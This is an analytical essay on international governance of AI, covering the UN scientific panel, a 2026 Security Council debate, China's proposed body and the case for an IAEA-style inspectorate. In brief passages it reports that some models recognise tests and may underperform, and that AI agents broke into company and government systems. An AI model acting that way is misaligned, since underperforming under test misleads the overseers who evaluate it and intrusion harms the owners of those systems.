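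Negotiators widened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the subject only to note that the Compact's own commitments concerned the non-military domain. The next draft added that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. By 17 July the text also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain, and the Assembly kept those words.

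The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes the exclusion as an explicit limit, although it is in the resolution's preamble and not in the numbered paragraphs that set out what the two bodies do. A lawyer could perhaps argue that this makes it only background. The panel leaves out autonomous weapons, all other military uses, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as far as this concerns the military. It may therefore study whether a chatbot could help a terrorist grow a dangerous virus, but not whether the chatbot could help an army do the same.

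The Assembly drew the opposite boundary in its 2024 resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which "does not cover" civilian AI. If a company sells the same model to banks and to an air force, each UN process can discuss only part of what it does. The Assembly could close this gap with another resolution. Until it does, neither the panel nor the Dialogue can contribute much to arms control, except by assessing the civilian models that armies may later adopt.

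### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, about 21 months after governments agreed to create the panel. According to the panel's figures, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The report's central warning, according to its web page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities.

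Several of the panel's findings bear on the need for an inspectorate. Developers largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform worse than they could. Governments want evidence before they act, but clear evidence may come too late. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes and voluntary promises, and found that few measure whether they work.

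The panel did not recommend a new agency, as it is not allowed to prescribe policy. It described the existing forums, including SC 42, the IEEE, the summits and the network of government institutes, as partial and ad hoc. It called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous discussion among developers, governments and scientists.

The General Assembly asked the two co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, only for a non-binding summary rather than a negotiated agreement. The second, due in New York in May 2027, goes slightly further, since its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international governance. When the UN launched the panel and the Dialogue in 2025, Isabella Wilkinson of the London think tank Chatham House called them "a symbolic triumph", according to Radio Rebelde's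 *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*, though she expected them to have little power in practice.

Two older scientific bodies offer a comparison: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
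|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | General Assembly, 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Two UN bodies, 1988 |
| Who writes | 40 members | More than 100 experts under one chair | Hundreds of volunteer scientists |
| What governments do | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers | Approve the summaries line by line |
| How often | Yearly, with briefs in between | About once a year | A full cycle takes five to seven years |
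| Subject | Benefits and risks of civilian AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate science, effects and responses |

The Safety Report is more specialised than the UN panel's work. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and that the experts had full discretion over the content. Far more governments back the UN panel, which spends more of its time on health, education and languages. The two are not fully independent, because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report on the problem of acting before the evidence is clear. If the UN could pay for only one large annual assessment, the Safety Report could supply most of the technical material.

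The IPCC's slow process makes its findings hard for governments to dismiss later, because they have approved the summary line by line. Diplomats used its first report, published in 1990, when they negotiated the 1992 climate convention. A cycle of five to seven years would be useless for frontier models, so the UN was right to let the AI panel approve its own text, although this means that no government has accepted the findings. Even approval does not commit a government permanently. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

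### The Security Council debate of September 2026

France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026 to hear from AI companies and scientists. The Council had debated AI before, most recently in September 2025 under South Korea's president, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. This time it had real incidents to discuss. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described how OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems. The same day, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

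Amodei had the most detailed requests. Besides the reporting of serious incidents, he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and stronger evaluation and verification (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he promised Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but said the problem was bigger than one company. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing such weapons by any means, so a new agreement would add most if it gave developers duties, such as testing whether their models give dangerous help.

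Altman was more general. He said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. He also said no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. These principles were much less specific than the inspectorate he had proposed in 2023.

Bengio disagreed with the executives about the cause of the danger. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions, and that they blame a race. He said the race was "not a law of nature" but a result of the companies' own choices. He asked for a licensing system for frontier AI, which the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier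 AI*, compares to the one for nuclear power. The comparison is useful because national regulators, not the IAEA, license power reactors. A similar system for AI would start with domestic law, and an international body would check that countries apply similar rules, which is close to what Trager and colleagues proposed.

The United States answered with a firm no. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the country was leading and would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and that bodies like it should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise. Guterres had used almost the same words in July to argue for the scientific panel. Both men think governments know too little, but Guterres concludes that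 they should build shared institutions, while Kratsios opposes giving those institutions power.

The other permanent members with positions reported in the press were friendlier but less specific than Amodei. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulatory frameworks, more cross-border cooperation, and equal attention to development and security. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, called for an international framework. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board, so it would be a natural place to launch something like Carney's proposal, but it works by consensus, so the United States, as a member, could block it.

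According to Delangue, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American models had more restrictions. This could be a reason for countries to adopt the same safety standards, so that nobody gains by choosing the least restricted model. But a global standard might also have taken away the tool the company needed. A sensible standard would have to give defenders access that it denies to the general public, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender.

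The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed after the 2025 debate that the UN designed many of its procedures in an era of telegrams. In the Security Council, however, disagreement among the permanent members is a bigger obstacle than slow procedure. The Council's response to the chemical attacks in Syria depended on whether those members agreed.

### China's proposed organisation

China has proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan at an AI conference there in July 2025, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. President Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea that autumn.

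As China described it, the organisation would share technology, help developing countries build their own capacity and bring national rules closer together. It would not carry out inspections. China presents it as an addition to the UN's work, which lets Beijing support the UN while leading its own institution. Many governments have good reason to be interested. The scientific panel reports that American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and a country with neither models nor chips may care more about getting access than about checking what the leaders in AI do.

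The organisation's status in late 2026 is unclear. Speeches are not enough to count it as a working institution, which would need members that have accepted a charter, a budget and a staff. Even then, the United States is very unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai. Without American membership, the organisation could help share the benefits of AI but could not verify a limit on American models. It might also encourage the United States to set up a rival organisation, with each writing standards for its own customers.

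### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with the IAEA is strongest for hardware. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a single supplier has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in the production of advanced AI. Uranium mining is less concentrated, since Kazakhstan, the largest producer, accounts for about two-fifths of it. The United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China holds 15 per cent. Inspectors could therefore reach 90 per cent of that capacity if just these two governments admitted them and neither exempted its military sites.

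Nuclear exporters have shown how suppliers can support inspections. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country without nuclear weapons unless it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities, though they made an exception for India in 2008. Chip exporters could similarly require buyers to accept inspections of their large data centres. This would work on most buyers but not on the United States, which helps to control the supply, and it would become less effective against China as Chinese companies learned to make better chips.

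States can give international inspectors access to private companies. Private utilities run reactors in Japan under IAEA safeguards, and OPCW teams visit private chemical plants, because the state has promised access. Sceptics often object that private companies, not governments, build frontier AI, and the panel counts 91 per cent of 2025's notable models as private, but this objection is weak on its own. A stronger objection is that an international agency would lack independent expertise. Governments built the first reactors and bombs, so they had their own experts who knew what inspectors should look for. Most AI expertise belongs to the companies that would be inspected, and they can pay far more than an agency could. Longer secondments and access to unreleased models would help, but the agency would depend on the industry for some years.

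Copying is a more serious difficulty. Unlike a country that gives away enriched uranium, a developer that publishes a model's weights still has them. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is public, and the panel says its developer then has almost no ability to prevent misuse. Users can also train the safeguards out of it. An agency that counted only large data centres would miss these copies, because people can run them on a server or two.

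Supporters of an agency can reply that training a new frontier model still takes a huge cluster, so inspectors could require tests before a developer releases the weights. That is a good argument for future models, but it doesn't address those already in circulation. A thief also needs to steal the weights only once, so the agency would have to set rules for securing them, as nuclear regulators do for plutonium. Even then, its controls would only delay the spread of a given capability, because the compute needed to achieve it keeps falling.

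The bargain behind the nuclear arrangement would be the hardest part to reproduce. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Nobody has offered a comparable deal for AI. Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI would help poor countries with access, but it would not require restraint from anyone in exchange.

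Such a deal could guarantee access to the best models and to computing power for countries that agree not to train models above a threshold and admit inspectors. If the supplier keeps the model on its own servers, it can enforce the deal by cutting off a country that breaks the rules, but many recipients fear being cut off. The panel notes that countries value downloadable models partly because the producer cannot take them away. If the supplier instead hands over the weights, it loses its leverage over the recipient and may spread the danger. Nuclear suppliers learned this from India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

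The NPT also placed most of its limits on countries that did not have nuclear weapons, while an agreement on frontier models would first have to restrain the two leaders, the United States and China. Other countries can offer these two little in return for slowing down. The two could only offer each other the same restraint, as the United States and Russia did under New START.

In June 1946 the United States tried to start nuclear arms control with a very powerful agency. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity in the world, with penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, so the plan failed. A cap on AI training runs could fail for a similar reason.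 If it took effect while American companies were ahead, China might see it as a way to make their lead permanent.

The IAEA opened in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted, and with a mission to spread peaceful nuclear technology. It gained the right to inspect all nuclear material in most countries only through agreements that followed the NPT of 1968. This history supports the case for starting with a modest body and strengthening it later, but it also shows how long that can take. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, all before the treaty existed.

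### Whether to prepare an agency now

A new agency for AI in general would be a mistake. It would duplicate standards bodies that work tolerably well, and it would make one organisation responsible for both drones and chatbots, although governments are willing to accept very different controls on each. The case for a new body is much stronger for the narrow task of inspecting frontier model development across borders. No existing organisation has the mandate or staff for this, and the UN's panel and Dialogue cannot take it on without new terms of reference.

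Twenty willing countries could found such an inspectorate next year, but it would achieve little without the United States and China because its inspectors would have hardly any frontier developers to visit. The position Kratsios set out in his speech rules out American membership for now. A future president might think differently, especially after a worse incident than the one at Hugging Face, and it would then matter how quickly an agency could start work.

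The chemical weapons treaty is a useful precedent. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Between those dates, a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors, chose their equipment and wrote their procedures, so the first inspections could begin within weeks of the treaty taking effect. A preparatory body for AI could do similar work without the right to enter anyone's data centre. It could train staff from many countries, run trial inspections at the sites of governments that volunteer, and compare tests with the national institutes.

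A preparatory body would cost far less than a full inspectorate and would not need American consent. But governments might treat it as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem, even though it would have no power to act. Its staff might also become attached to methods that the technology has overtaken, the kind of lock-in Cihon and colleagues warned about. A fixed term of perhaps five years, renewed only if the trial inspections had caught planted violations, would reduce both risks.
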